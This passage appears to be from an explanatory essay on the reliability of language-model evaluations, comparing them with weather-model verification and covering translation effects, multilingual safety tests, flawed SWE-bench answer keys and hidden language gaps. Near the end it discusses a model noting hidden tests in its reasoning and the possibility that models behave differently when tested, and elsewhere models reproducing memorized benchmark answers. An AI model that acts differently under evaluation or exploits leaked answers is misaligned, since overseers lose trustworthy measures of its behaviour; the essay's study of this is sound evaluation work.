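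The researchers used a language model to translate about a fifth of the non-English questions. To check the effect, they compared human and language-model translations of the same questions from two benchmarks. The tested models scored higher on the language-model version in all 23 comparisons, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On Belebele, a reading test, accuracy was 94.1% with human translations, 97.7% with language-model translations and 98.8% in English. Using language-model translations therefore removed about three quarters of the gap between the human-translated and English versions.

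Poor translations can have the opposite effect. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, link translation errors to lower scores. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), which checks Icelandic tests, rates only 20% of the questions in one machine-translated test as sound, compared with 55% in a localized version. A bad translation can make a question unanswerable, while a fluent one that stays close to the English can make it too easy. Without human checks, it is hard to know whether translation has raised or lowered a model's score.

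### Safety tests across languages

Safety tests often combine machine translation with an AI judge. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages. No native speaker checked the translations or the judge's verdicts. The highest rate, 24% for one group of Yoruba prompts, is based on six unsafe responses.

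*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) reports a better-controlled test run by government institutes. It covered two models in ten languages, and native speakers checked the translations and graded the responses. The models' protections were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, although their privacy protections were weaker in English.

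The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili. Japanese has far more written data than Kiswahili, so scarce data cannot fully explain the disagreement. The judge often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

Literal translation can also miss how people in a particular place would phrase a harmful request. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) pairs literal translations with localized prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, the internal signal associated with refusing a harmful request was less than 10% as strong as in English. This measurement does not show how often the models gave harmful responses.

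### Wrong answer keys

Even tests with automatic grading can have bad references. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some correct code failed because the tests required a function name that the problem description didn't include.

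OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

The flaws also give an advantage to models trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the problem didn't mention, drawn from the software's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce problem details or solutions for some tasks. A weather model scored against the reanalysis it trained on has a similar advantage, but these models can memorize the individual answers.

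OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen to 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions, so faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them.

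### Averages that hide a language

The 25 models tested by Du and colleagues had similar accuracies in English, from 87.1% to 91.4%. In Tamil, the eight built on the base model Qwen3.8 lost 13.6–17.8 percentage points, while the other 17 lost 2.9–5.7. A 15-point loss in one of 14 equally weighted languages lowers the overall average by only 1.1 points. A global average hides the doubled error over Chad in the same way.

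A model's rank on the English leaderboard only moderately predicted its performance across languages. The most accurate model over all 14 languages ranked 17th on the leaderboard. Du and colleagues note that their mix of tasks also differed from the leaderboard's, so language does not explain all of the change in rankings.

### Four checks

An independent reference is the most direct way to find shared errors. GraphCast's winds stayed close to ERA5 at four Antarctic stations, and only the station measurements showed that both were wrong. For language models, the equivalent is a sample of answers graded by qualified people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim use about 100 trusted labels to estimate the accuracy of AI judges and detect shared mistakes. That many labels are enough for a rough check. If a judge grades 90 of 100 answers correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 83% to 95%.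 A sample in English is also weak evidence of the judge's accuracy in Japanese.

Scoring models against several references can show whether a result depends on the choice of reference. GraphCast looked much better than the other models over dry parts of Africa only when the reference was CHIRPS. For language models, the gap between scores in English and in other languages depends on who translated the questions. A second reference adds little if it shares an origin with the first, so a human translation is a better check on a language model's translation than one from another language model.

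Scores for separate groups need a suitable baseline. Judged by raw errors, learned weather models seemed to perform badly in rich countries, probably because the weather there varies more. For multiple-choice questions, the minimum baseline is the score from random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Many models in *AfrIFact* scored little better than chance until the prompt included worked examples, which raised some scores by up to 43 percentage points. A low score may therefore reflect the test format as well as the language.

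Finally, researchers can withhold training data on purpose. Retraining FourCastNet without strong cyclones exposed a failure that ordinary scores missed. In the nearest equivalent for languages, Du and colleagues varied the data in the last stage of training across 81 runs. Skills learned in English transferred to other languages, and a few thousand examples in the target language reduced large losses without eliminating them. But the base models had already completed their original training, so these runs don't test a model trained without any Tamil. A full test would require training from scratch, probably with small models to limit the cost. Removing a topic from text is also harder than removing cyclones below a certain pressure, because the same information can appear in many forms.

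### Where the comparison breaks down

Forecasters can soon check a weather forecast against measurements that do not depend on their opinions. For example, anyone with a thermometer can check tomorrow's temperature forecast for Nairobi. Some language-model tasks, such as predicting an election, also have outcomes to check against. But people have to judge whether a response encourages crime or whether a literature review is useful. In the International Network's joint test, human graders sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again.

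The right answer can also depend on where the user lives. One prompt in the joint test concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese graders worked under Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired, so the prompt no longer described a violation. The shared-error formula requires a single true value, which a task like this may not have, so an AI judge and a person can disagree without either being wrong.

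This difference is smaller where nobody measures the weather. A forecast for an unobserved valley, or for 2049, has no available outcome either.

Testing can also change what a language model does, which is not a concern with a weather model. AIFS receives the same kinds of numbers in a test as in daily use, and nothing in them would make it forecast differently during a test. But a language model's prompt can contain clues that it is being tested. While solving one SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model took the tests into account in its reasoning, but this does not show that its code would have been different in ordinary use.

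If a model behaves differently during tests, even a perfect answer key would not reveal it, because evaluators can only use the key to grade what the model does in the test. They would also need to compare the test results with the model's behaviour on similar tasks in ordinary use.

The causes of shared error are less clear for language models than for weather models, where the shared reanalysis is a known cause. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim could not identify why leading language models make the same mistakes. One form of additional training slightly reduced the correlation between small judges' errors, so it did not reproduce the pattern. Choosing a judge from another company therefore gives less assurance of independence than choosing a thermometer whose readings the reanalysis never used.

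Language tests have one advantage over weather tests, which is that evaluators can ask the same question in Tamil and English but can't run the same storm over Chad and Germany. If the translation is sound, this makes it easier to tell whether a model failed because it is weak in that language or because the question is hard.
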